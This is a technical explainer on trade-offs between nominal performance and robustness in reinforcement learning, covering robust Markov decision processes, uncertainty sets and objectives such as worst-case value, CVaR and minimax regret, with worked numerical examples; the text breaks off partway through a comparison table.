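# Trade-offs between nominal performance and robustness in reinforcement learning agents

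## What nominal performance and robustness mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The framework covers problems as different as managing an inventory and playing Atari games.

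A learning agent rarely knows exactly how its actions lead to rewards, so it works from an estimate that can be wrong. Nominal performance measures how well the agent does if the estimate is right. Robustness measures how well it does under the worst error its designer considers possible. Behaviour that scores well on one measure often scores badly on the other, and in small problems one can calculate the trade-off exactly.

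### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

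The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at each step, which is how the model worked in the 1950s. Returns vary from run to run, so researchers usually compare policies by expected return.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with three states. From a start state, the agent moves to either a good state, where the reward is 1, or a bad state, where the reward is 0, and then goes back to the start. Of its two actions, left reaches the good state with probability p and right reaches it with probability 1 − p. A policy that reaches the good state with probability q on each round has an expected return of γq / (1 − γ²) from the start, where γ is the discount factor.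 With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the expected return is 2.84 for always going left and 1.89 for always going right.

Many learning methods score single actions instead of whole policies. The Q-value of an action, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define it, is the expected discounted reward for taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies

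Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′.

In the three-state example, the optimal Q-value is 2.84 for left and 2.66 for right. The gap is small because a single wrong turn loses the agent only one round. An agent with the correct Q-values can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest one.

Q-learning finds these values by trial and error. Watkins proposed it in a PhD thesis as a way to learn good control without first building a model of the transition probabilities or expected rewards, according to Royal Holloway, the college that hosts a page on its history. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes that one entry:

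new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ V(s′)].

The learning rate α sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Suppose the old entry is 2.0, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 3.0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new evidence is then 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and the new entry is 2.0 + 0.1 × (3.7 − 2.0) = 2.17.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

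Endless trials are what no real agent has. Watkins and Dayan also considered an agent that stores its experience and replays it over and over. In the limit, they pointed out, replay yields the best actions for the sample the agent happened to observe, which may not be the best actions for the environment that produced it. An ordinary learner with finite data is therefore optimising for an estimate, even if it never writes a model down. That estimate, the single best guess at the rewards and transition probabilities, is the nominal model. (Robust learners alter the update itself.)

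### Chance and ignorance

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance within a model, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which model is true. Only epistemic uncertainty causes trouble here. If a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, someone who knows that probability still cannot predict the next payout. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and an agent that maximises expected return already accounts for it.

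Suppose the 0.6 comes from six wins in ten pulls. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is then roughly 0.3 either way, so the true win rate could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.9. With sixty wins in a hundred pulls, the margin falls to about 0.1. More pulls reduce the uncertainty about the win rate, but individual payouts vary as much as before.

A Markov decision process with fixed parameters represents random outcomes but not uncertainty about the parameters themselves. The obvious way to use one with finite data is to plug in the observed averages and solve for the best policy. Grand-Clément objects that returns can depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the averages may do badly under a similar model. Nilim and El Ghaoui make a stronger claim in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*,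 that estimation errors may have a huge effect on the solution.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, which contains the models that the designer does not rule out. Often this set is a region around the nominal model, whose size is called the radius. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe planning with such a set as a game. The agent picks actions to raise its reward, and an opponent, conventionally called "nature", picks a model from the set to lower it. The opponent is a device for finding the lowest return that a policy could get within the set, not an assumption that the world is hostile.

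### Two measures and the gap between them

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give each policy two scores. Nominal performance, P(π), is the expected return of π if the nominal model is true. Worst-case value, R(π), is the lowest expected return of π under any model in the uncertainty set. Both are expectations, so R(π) measures the average return under the worst model for π, not the return from an unlucky run.

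Let π_nom be a policy that maximises P and π_rob a policy that maximises R. Two differences then sum up the choice between them:

- cost of robustness = P(π_nom) − P(π_rob)
- protection gained = R(π_rob) − R(π_nom)

The differences P(π_nom) − P(π_rob) and R(π_rob) − R(π_nom) cannot be negative, because π_nom maximises P and π_rob maximises R. If one policy maximises both scores, it can serve as both π_nom and π_rob, so both differences are zero and there is no trade-off. Otherwise, both differences are positive, because π_rob does not maximise P and π_nom does not maximise R.

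Two policies can share the highest nominal performance but have different worst-case values. A designer who picks the more fragile one could gain robustness without losing nominal performance, so the choice between them involves no trade-off. Choosing the policy with the highest R among those that are nominally optimal avoids this problem.

As long as the nominal model itself belongs to the uncertainty set, R(π) can never exceed P(π). The four numbers then fall in a fixed order:

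R(π_nom) ≤ R(π_rob) ≤ P(π_rob) ≤ P(π_nom).

The nominal performance that a robust policy gives up plus the worst-case performance it gains can never exceed P(π_nom) − R(π_nom), the amount by which the ordinary policy's performance could fall. If that amount is small, the designer can keep the ordinary policy, because robust planning would change nominal and worst-case performance only slightly.

A large uncertainty set creates a trade-off between nominal performance and robustness only if the error affects some policies more than others. Suppose every reward is off by the same unknown amount. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to all rewards does not change which policies are optimal. The nominal policy is therefore also optimal in the worst case, however large the error might be.

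The guarantee from the worst-case value depends on the set. If the designer builds the set from data by a procedure whose sets contain the true model 95 per cent of the time, then the expected return of π_rob in the real environment is at least R(π_rob) with probability at least 95 per cent. If the sets contain the true model less often than the designer supposes, the guaranteed probability is lower too.

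### A safe action and a risky one

The smallest decision problem with a trade-off between nominal performance and robustness has one state and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action has a mean reward of 0.6 under the nominal model, but its true mean may lie anywhere within a radius δ of 0.6.

An ordinary learner compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes the risky action, whatever δ is. A learner that maximises worst-case value compares 0.6 − δ with 0.5, so it takes the risky action if δ is at most 0.1 and the safe action otherwise. When δ is exactly 0.1, the two actions tie and the learner picks the one with the better nominal score. The amounts below are per step.

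| Radius δ | Worst case of the risky action | Worst-case learner takes | Cost of robustness | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.49 | safe | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | safe | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | safe | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | safe | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At δ = 0.3, the robust choice earns 0.1 less reward per step than the nominal choice under nominal conditions, and 0.2 more in the worst case. If the agent faces the same choice forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both differences grow tenfold, to 1 and 2.

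Past the switch, the loss in nominal performance stays at 0.1 because the agent has already given up the risky action. The protection is δ − 0.1, which keeps growing with the radius. Robustness therefore looks more worthwhile as the designer becomes less sure, partly as an artefact of the measure. Widening the set lowers R(π_nom) by definition, whether or not the designer has learnt anything new about the risky action.

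In the row for δ = 0.11, just past the switching point, the agent gives up 0.1 in nominal performance to gain only 0.01 in protection. A pure worst-case rule accepts this trade because it gives nominal performance no weight. Xu and Mannor criticize worst-case analysis more generally for treating the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set, even though it may well be close to the truth. They warn that the resulting policy can be mediocre under every possible model, and that its merits depend heavily on an uncertainty set that designers often choose by ad hoc criteria. Other objectives, such as a weighted blend of P and R, move the switching point.

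Cost and protection also don't predict what the agent will actually lose or save by playing safe, because each assumes a particular true mean. The agent loses 0.1 only if the true mean is 0.6, and it saves 0.2 only if the true mean is 0.3. If the true mean is 0.55, playing safe loses 0.05. If it is 0.9, which the set at δ = 0.3 also allows, playing safe loses 0.4, and neither measure reflects that loss.

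The same switch appears when the transitions are uncertain instead of the rewards. In the three-state example, let the nominal value of p be 0.6 and let the true value lie within δ of it. Always going left reaches the good state with probability 0.6 under the nominal model and 0.6 − δ in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin between left and right reaches it with probability 0.5 whatever p is, because any error in p lowers one action's chance of success and raises the other's by the same amount. The coin toss serves as the safe action, even though it doesn't look cautious, and it becomes the best worst-case policy once δ exceeds 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, it lowers the nominal expected return by 0.47 compared with always going left and raises the worst-case expected return by 0.95, the same ratio of one to two.

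Uncertain rewards are easier to analyse than uncertain transitions. When the transition probabilities are known, a policy determines the discounted frequency with which the agent takes each action in each state. The expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so finding the worst case means minimising a linear function over the uncertainty set. Standard algorithms do this exactly and quickly for sets with flat sides. When the transitions are uncertain, the frequencies also change with the model. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

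### Where the ideas came from

Choosing π_rob applies the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Wald stated it for losses, as minimising the maximum risk, in work that culminated in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), according to a University of St Andrews biography. The rule needs no probabilities over the possible worlds, so it is useful when nobody can supply them, but it ignores every outcome except the worst. If the best case of the risky action rose from 0.9 to 9 and its worst case stayed at 0.3, the rule would still pick the safe action.

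Robust optimisation extended worst-case reasoning to mathematical programming, the task of finding the best solution that satisfies a list of constraints. Xu and Mannor trace this approach to Soyster in 1973 and to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in 1999, who required a solution to satisfy the constraints for every value of the uncertain data within a set. The first paper on robust Markov decision processes, by Satia and Lave, also appeared in 1973, but the subject became an active field only in the mid-2000s.

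Two papers from 2005 gave robust planning the form it still has. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) was motivated by the sensitivity of optimal policies to estimation error. Their earlier conference paper had shown that, for suitable uncertainty sets, robust planning takes barely more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results of ordinary planning carry over to robust planning when the uncertainty set is "rectangular", which roughly means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action.

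Both papers sought the best worst-case performance and gave the nominal model no special status. Xu and Mannor restored that status soon afterwards by treating nominal performance P and robustness R as two objectives of the same problem. As far as they knew, no one had yet addressed the excessive caution of worst-case planning in Markov decision processes.

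## Describing what the agent does not know

The examples so far took the radius δ as given. A real designer has to work it out, after first deciding what kinds of error the uncertainty set should contain. This means specifying whether the rewards, the transitions, or both are uncertain, and whether the worst case can vary freely from one state to the next. The designer also has to specify whether the true model stays fixed while the agent acts and whether the agent sees the rewards it receives. These choices determine how hard the planning problem is and can change which action is best.

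### Uncertain rewards

Suppose first that the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. The expected return is then the frequency-weighted sum of rewards from the previous section, Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a). The weights μ(s, a), called state-action frequencies, are

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, an agent that always goes left has a total frequency of 5.26 in the start state, 2.84 in the good state and 1.89 in the bad state. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1, so the return is 2.84, as before. If that reward were really 0.7, the return would fall by 0.3 × 2.84 = 0.85. An error in a reward changes the return in proportion to the error but doesn't change the frequencies.

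A set of non-negative numbers μ(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation for every state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a).

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a. Grand-Clément uses these equations to show that a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, can do as well in the worst case as any policy that remembers past states and actions. For any policy with a memory, some stationary policy has the same frequencies. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward function in the set, and so the same worst-case value. The set only needs to be compact (here, closed and bounded), so it can have any shape and can make the rewards of different states depend on each other.

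If the designer can list K reward functions r₁, …, r_K, the best worst-case policy is the solution of a linear program:

maximise v
subject to v ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for i = 1, …, K,
the flow equations, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

At the solution, v is the worst-case value. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of state s. Each extra scenario adds one constraint.

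In the simplest case, each reward has its own interval of possible values. Visit frequencies cannot be negative, so the worst case puts every reward at the bottom of its interval. The designer can then run any ordinary planning method with the lower limits instead of the estimates.

### A best policy that depends on the starting state

Ordinary planning always has a single policy that is best from every starting state, but robust planning may not when one unknown affects the rewards of several states. Grand-Clément shows this with two states, here called A and B, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first reward counts. The rewards depend on one unknown number t between 0 and 1.

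| State | First action pays | Second action pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − t | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2t − 1 |

An agent that starts in B should take the first action and collect 0, because the second gives −1 if t = 0. If the agent instead starts in A or B with equal probability, the first action in A is at least as good as the second for every t, so the agent takes it there. If it takes the first action in B with probability y, its expected return is y/2 when t = 0, (1 − y)/2 when t = 1, and in between for any other t. The smaller of these two returns is largest at y = 1/2, where the worst-case expected return is 0.25. Always taking the first action in B would guarantee only 0.

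The coin toss in B helps because a low t, which makes the gamble in B bad, also makes the reward in A high. The chance of having started in A therefore hedges the gamble. An agent that knows it started in B has no such hedge, so an agent following the best plan for a random start would abandon that plan if it landed in B and recalculated the worst case from there.

The linear program still solves the problem, since the scenarios t = 0 and t = 1 are enough, but the designer has to specify how the agent starts. Giving each state its own independent t would remove this requirement, because the first action would then be best in both states from any start. But with a random start, the worst-case value would drop from 0.25 to 0.

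### Uncertain transitions and rectangular sets

Errors in transition probabilities compound. If a machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it works, and survives each step with probability p, its expected return is 1 / (1 − γp). With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for p = 1, 5.26 for p = 0.9 and 3.57 for p = 0.8, so the first drop of 0.1 in p lowers the return by 4.74 and the second by 1.69. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the flow equations are too, and the linear program above no longer applies.

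Rectangularity gets around this. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities out of one state put no restriction on those out of any other, so the designer allows every combination. It is sa-rectangular if the same holds for every pair of a state and an action. The name comes from ordinary rectangles, in which the choice of a horizontal coordinate does not limit the vertical one. For a fixed policy, finding the worst case in a rectangular set is itself a Markov decision process, in which each "action" is a choice of transition probabilities and the aim is a low return. The usual state-by-state methods then work. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, call the sa-rectangular class the standard one in the literature. (MDP is short for Markov decision process.)

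The assumption can't be relaxed much. Grand-Clément proves that the state-by-state recursion is correct for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Sets that don't meet this condition can still be tractable, but only for restricted kinds of problem.

Rectangularity can also change the recommended behaviour. In the three-state example with δ = 0.3, p lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the coin toss was the best worst-case policy. This set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because one p governs both actions. If the designer gives each action its own interval, the set becomes sa-rectangular. Left then succeeds with probability at least 0.3, right with at least 0.1, and the coin toss with at least 0.2 instead of 0.5. The best worst-case policy is now to go left every time, which is also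 the nominal policy. The nominal return given up for robustness falls from 0.47 to zero, while the best guaranteed return falls from 2.37 to 1.42. The designer's knowledge of p has not changed, but the new set leaves out the fact that right does well whenever left does badly.

When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, a convex s-rectangular set still keeps the problem tractable, as long as each reward depends only on the state and the action. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members.) Rewards that depend on the next state can make the problem harder, because the expected reward then multiplies one unknown by another. Suppose a transition has probability 0 and reward 0 in one model, and probability 1 and reward 1 in another. The model halfway between them has an expected reward of 0.25, not 0.5. Grand-Clément proves, with an argument found using ChatGPT,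 that evaluating a single policy can then be NP-hard even for convex s-rectangular sets. The problem becomes tractable again if every state-action pair has its own separate reward and transition sets.

### Fixed and changing models

Suppose in the three-state example that p is either 0 or 1 and the designer does not know which. If p stays fixed, the agent can toss a coin on the first round, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, Grand-Clément's formula for this policy gives a guaranteed return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If p can change between rounds, the first result carries no information about the next, so the agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees 2.37.

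Memory helps in the fixed case only because the set has just two members. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the best guarantee would be 2.37 even for a fixed p, because every policy earns exactly that at p = 0.5. More generally, memory cannot improve the guarantee for any convex, compact and s-rectangular set, because a stationary policy achieves the best worst-case value.

Links between states also become irrelevant when the model can change at every visit. If the transition probabilities can vary after the agent reaches a state, a stationary policy has the same worst-case value over the original set as over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. If they can also vary after the agent picks its action, the same holds for the smallest sa-rectangular set. A designer who expects the environment to drift in this way can therefore use a rectangular set without making the worst-case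 value more pessimistic. If the designer instead believes the true model is fixed, the rectangular set contains models that cannot occur, so its worst-case value is still a valid lower bound but may be loose.

Under the standard definition, a policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. Letting it depend on past rewards too cannot raise the best worst-case value if the set of reward functions is convex, but it can if the designer supplies a list of separate scenarios.

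### Setting the radius from data

For a reward between 0 and 1, a designer can take the radius from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The chance that the average of n independent observations misses the true mean by h or more is at most 2 exp(−2nh²). Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for h gives

h = √(ln 40 / 2n).

The half-width from Hoeffding's bound is about 0.43 after ten observations, 0.30 after 21 and 0.10 after 185. The usual margin of error gave a rough 0.3 for ten pulls of the slot machine, but it is an approximation that can fail in small samples. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for every sample size and every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1.

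When each reward has its own 95 per cent interval, the probability that all the intervals are right can be lower than 95 per cent. With 100 rewards, about five intervals could be wrong. The simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the intervals, which replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000.

| Radius | Observations needed, one reward | Observations needed of each of 100 rewards |
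|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 415 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,659 |

When choosing between a safe 0.5 and a risky 0.6, the worst-case learner switched to the risky action once the radius δ was down to 0.1. With a Hoeffding radius, that switch requires 185 observations of the risky action averaging 0.6. Halving the radius takes four times as many observations, while covering a hundred rewards instead of one takes only 2.2 times as many observations of each.

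Transition probabilities work much the same way. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the common method, which is to count how often each action led from each state to each next state, put a confidence interval around each observed proportion, and divide the permitted error among all the transitions. With ten states and four actions, that makes 400 intervals. If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the interval for every next state runs from 0 to 1.

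Another option is to set a single radius for each state-action pair, which limits how far its transition probabilities, taken together, can be from the nominal ones. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed discount factor, exact planning is efficient if the distance is the sum of the absolute differences or the largest one. With Euclidean distance, exact planning is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a problem from 1976 for which they know of no polynomial-time algorithm. An approximate answer is still easy to compute.

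These guarantees cover only sampling error. They assume independent observations and a sample size that does not depend on the results, and an agent that chooses its own actions can easily violate these assumptions. They also assume that the data come from the environment where the agent will act. If the designer collected the data in a simulator, more data will shrink the radius without reducing the difference between the simulator and the real system. Designers of larger systems often use the disagreement within an ensemble of learned models instead, which carries no comparable guarantee.

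### When separate worst cases add up

Suppose an agent follows a route through ten states and collects one reward in each, with no discounting. Each reward has an estimated mean of 0.6 from 21 observations, which gives a lower limit of 0.3. The nominal total is 6, and a rectangular set gives a worst case of 3. For the true total to be that low, all ten estimates would have to be too high by 0.3. Each estimate has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being too high by that much, so if the errors are independent, the chance for all ten is below one in 10¹⁵.

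For a route fixed before anyone looks at the data, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all 210 observations together. The margin on the total is then 0.94 instead of 3, because errors in different states partly cancel. A planner cannot simply use this margin for every route, since it picks its route by looking at the estimates and will favour routes whose estimates happen to be too high. But the gap between the two margins shows that much of the caution can come from the shape of the set rather than from a lack of data.

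One way to rule out such pile-ups is to cap the number of states whose parameters differ from the nominal ones, as Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) do in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. The parameters of a deviating state can take any value in that state's own set. With a cap of two, the worst case for the ten-state route is 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 5.4. In an adaptive version of the model, the cap applies to deviations during a run, and the designer can plan state by state again by adding to each state a count of the deviations so far. A cap of k then multiplies the number of states by k + 1.

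Grand-Clément points out that in the adaptive version, the agent has to know when a deviation has occurred. An agent that sees only which state came next usually cannot tell an altered probability from bad luck. The cap also suits a system in which a few parts may be broken and the rest behave as specified better than it suits sampling error, since every estimate from finite data is a little wrong.

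For sampling error in the rewards, a more natural choice is to limit the total error. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, keep the transitions fixed and allow any reward function within a distance α of the nominal one. If the distance is Euclidean, the worst-case value has a simple form:

nominal return − α √(Σ μ(s, a)²).

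The second term penalises a policy for relying heavily on a few rewards. The penalty is √10 × α, or about 3.2α, for collecting ten different rewards once each, and 10α for collecting one reward ten times. This is sensible because ten separate errors partly cancel, while a repeated error does not. In experiments, Gadot and colleagues found the resulting policies less conservative than those from rectangular sets.

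Sometimes the designer knows why the errors are correlated. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable channels. The chance that a command gets through varies from place to place, but it is always a known combination of the two channels' unknown reliabilities, so an observation made anywhere narrows the range of those two numbers. In the simplest case, several transitions have the same probability and the designer can pool their counts. If 25 states share one failure probability and each supplies 21 observations, pooling reduces the Hoeffding radius from 0.30 to 0.06.

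The resulting set is tighter but not rectangular, so computing the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in a series of larger sets that make the problem easier to solve. Each gives a valid guarantee, but the tighter ones take longer to compute. On their benchmarks, the method gave substantially tighter uncertainty estimates than separate intervals did.

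Some links between states do not reduce the caution, though. In one well-studied model, the transition probabilities everywhere are known blends of a few unknown distributions over next states. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value in this model as under the sa-rectangular set that ignores the link. This is because the version of each shared distribution that leads most often to low-value states is the worst one wherever that distribution appears. In the two-state example with the unknown t, by contrast, the value of t that was worst for one state was best for the other, and this conflict raised the guarantee.

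## Choosing what the agent should maximise

An uncertainty set contains the models that a designer considers plausible. Let V(π, M) be the expected return of policy π if model M is true. Often one policy has a higher return than another in some models and a lower return in others, so to compare them the designer needs a rule for combining each policy's returns into a single score. Taking the lowest return is one such rule.

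The main candidate objectives can be distinguished using a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a risky action with an estimated mean reward of 0.6. Let the uncertainty radius δ be 0.3, so the risky action's true mean m lies between 0.3 and 0.9. An agent that takes the risky action with probability q then has an expected reward of 0.5 + q(m − 0.5) per step.

### Worst case and weighted sum

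In this example, the worst-case value R(π) is 0.5 − 0.2q. It is highest at q = 0, so the agent takes the safe action. As with Wald's maximin rule, the designer doesn't need to assign probabilities to the models, but the worst-case model alone determines the choice, however far-fetched it is.

A weighted sum gives the nominal model some influence back:

maximise w P(π) + (1 − w) R(π), with w between 0 and 1.

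In the example, the sum is 0.5 + (0.3w − 0.2)q, so the agent takes the risky action when w exceeds 2/3. One can read w as the probability that the nominal model is right, with the remaining probability going to whichever model is worst for the policy. This objective suits a designer who trusts the estimate, but not completely.

The weight is hard to choose because its effect depends on the radius. The threshold is 1 − 0.1/δ, which is 1/2 at δ = 0.2 and 3/4 at δ = 0.4. Suppose a designer sets w to 0.7 and later asks for a higher confidence level, which widens the set from δ = 0.3 to δ = 0.4. The agent then switches from the risky action to the safe one on the same data. A designer without a particular w in mind can compute the best policy for every w and examine the whole trade-off curve.

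### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

Other rules need a probability for each model. Designers usually get these probabilities by Bayesian methods, starting from a prior distribution over models and updating it with data. The calculations below use a uniform belief about m between 0.3 and 0.9.

The percentile criterion looks for the highest return that a policy reaches with a chosen confidence:

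maximise y subject to Pr[V(π, M) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − β.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed criteria of this kind as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views. At β = 0 the criterion is the worst case, and at β = 0.5 it is the median. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give 0.05 as a typical choice. In the example, a fraction β of the belief lies below 0.3 + 0.6β, so the agent takes the risky action once β exceeds 1/3. At β = 0.05 the risky action is valued at 0.33 and the safe action at 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action.

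The criterion is useful because y is a lower bound on the true return, at a stated confidence. Behzadian and colleagues point out that if the bound is too low, the people in charge can collect more data or try another method before they deploy anything. The criterion also applies to the total return, in which independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the agent chooses between a route with ten safe rewards of 0.5 and a route with ten risky rewards, whose means are independent and uniform between 0.3 and 0.9. The risky route's worst-case total is 3, below the safe total of 5, but its 5th percentile is about 5.1. At β = 0.05 the agent therefore takes the risky route, although it would choose a single safe reward over a single risky one.

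Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that the percentile criterion ignores both the mean return and the tail below the percentile. Suppose the agent believes that the risky action's mean reward has a 4 per cent chance of being −100 and is otherwise 0.6. The 5th percentile is 0.6, so at β = 0.05 the agent prefers the risky action to the safe 0.5, although the expected reward under this belief is about −3.4. Lobo and colleagues add that the criterion is non-convex and hard to optimise. The usual workaround is to optimise for the worst case over a confidence region, but these regions are often so large that the policy is overcautious.

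Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does respond to the tail, because it is the mean return over the worst fraction β of the belief:

CVaR(π) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − V(π, M), 0)] / β }.

In the case with the possible −100, the CVaR of the risky action at β = 0.05 is about −80. Under the uniform belief, its CVaR is 0.3 + 0.3β, which exceeds 0.5 when β is above 2/3. The weighted sum had the same threshold because, for a uniform belief centred on the nominal mean, the average of the worst fraction β is exactly β times the nominal value plus (1 − β) times the worst case. A small β still makes the agent cautious. At β = 0.05, the CVaR of the ten-reward risky route is about 4.9, so the agent takes the safe route.

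Lobo and colleagues maximise a weighted combination of the mean return and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases. This lets the designer choose how much the worst cases count separately from what fraction of cases to include in them. The designer must justify both parameters, as well as the belief, a probability distribution over models. When the transitions are uncertain, finding the best policy is NP-hard. A sampling version called k-of-N robustness draws N models from the belief and averages over the k worst.

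The tail here consists of the models in which the agent performs worst. Much of the literature on risk instead applies the same formula to the agent's worst runs within one known model.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it compares each policy with what the agent could have achieved:

minimise over π the maximum over M of [V\*(M) − V(π, M)],

where V\*(M) is the highest return that any policy can get in M. In the example, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the interval. If m = 0.9, the agent should have taken the risky action, and its regret is 0.4(1 − q). If m = 0.3, it should have played safe, and its regret is 0.2q. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at q = 2/3, where both are about 0.13. An agent that cannot randomise takes the risky action, whose largest regret is 0.2, against 0.4 for the safe one.

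The worst-case rule picks the safe action because it depends only on what happens when m is low. Minimax regret also takes into account the 0.4 that the agent gives up by choosing the safe action when m is high. Raising the upper limit for m from 0.9 to 9 would not change the worst-case choice, but it would lead a minimax-regret agent to take the risky action with probability 0.98.

The choice between worst-case return and regret depends on whether returns should be compared between models. Suppose we add 0.9 − m to the reward for both actions. The difference between the actions stays the same in every model, so every regret does too. But the risky action now gives 0.9 in every model and the safe action gives between 0.5 and 1.1, so the worst-case rule switches to the risky action. The switch is reasonable if the rewards are sums of money, because a model in which everything pays less really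 is worse. If the models are rival guesses about what a person wants, the overall level of reward in each may be arbitrary, and the switch then results only from how those levels were set.

Arbitrary levels of this kind arise in practice from potential-based reward shaping, a common way to speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that standard reward sets contain many rewards that differ only in this way. They keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards and set Φ to zero in the starting state, which leaves the worst-case values unchanged. In their experiments,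 the smaller set led to higher returns and faster learning than existing robust methods.

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an action the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose the agent cannot randomise and gains a third action, which pays 0.9 at m = 0.3 and falls linearly to 0 at m = 0.9. The largest regrets are now 0.4 for the safe action, 0.6 for the risky one and 0.9 for the new one. The agent therefore switches from the risky action to the safe one, even though it ranks the new action last.

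Minimax regret has received less attention in this field than the worst case. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes most robust methods up to then as worst-case methods. When only the rewards are uncertain, the computation is not the obstacle. For K reward functions r₁, …, r_K, the designer first finds the best return Vᵢ\* for each by ordinary planning and then solves

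minimise z
subject to z ≥ Vᵢ\* − Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for i = 1, …, K,
the flow equations, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Maximising CVaR also leads to a linear program if each reward function has a probability. The percentile criterion generally does not, because solving it requires choosing which reward functions to exclude from the guarantee.

### Priors or worst cases

A Bayesian would maximise the expected return under the belief, E[V(π, M)]. When only the rewards are uncertain, this requires no new method, because the agent can plan with the mean of each reward. Under the uniform belief, the risky action has a mean reward of 0.6, so the agent takes it at any radius. The table gives the conditions for the other rules.

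| Objective | Takes the risky action, for δ above 0.1 | At δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | never | never |
| Weighted sum | if w > 1 − 0.1/δ | if w > 2/3 |
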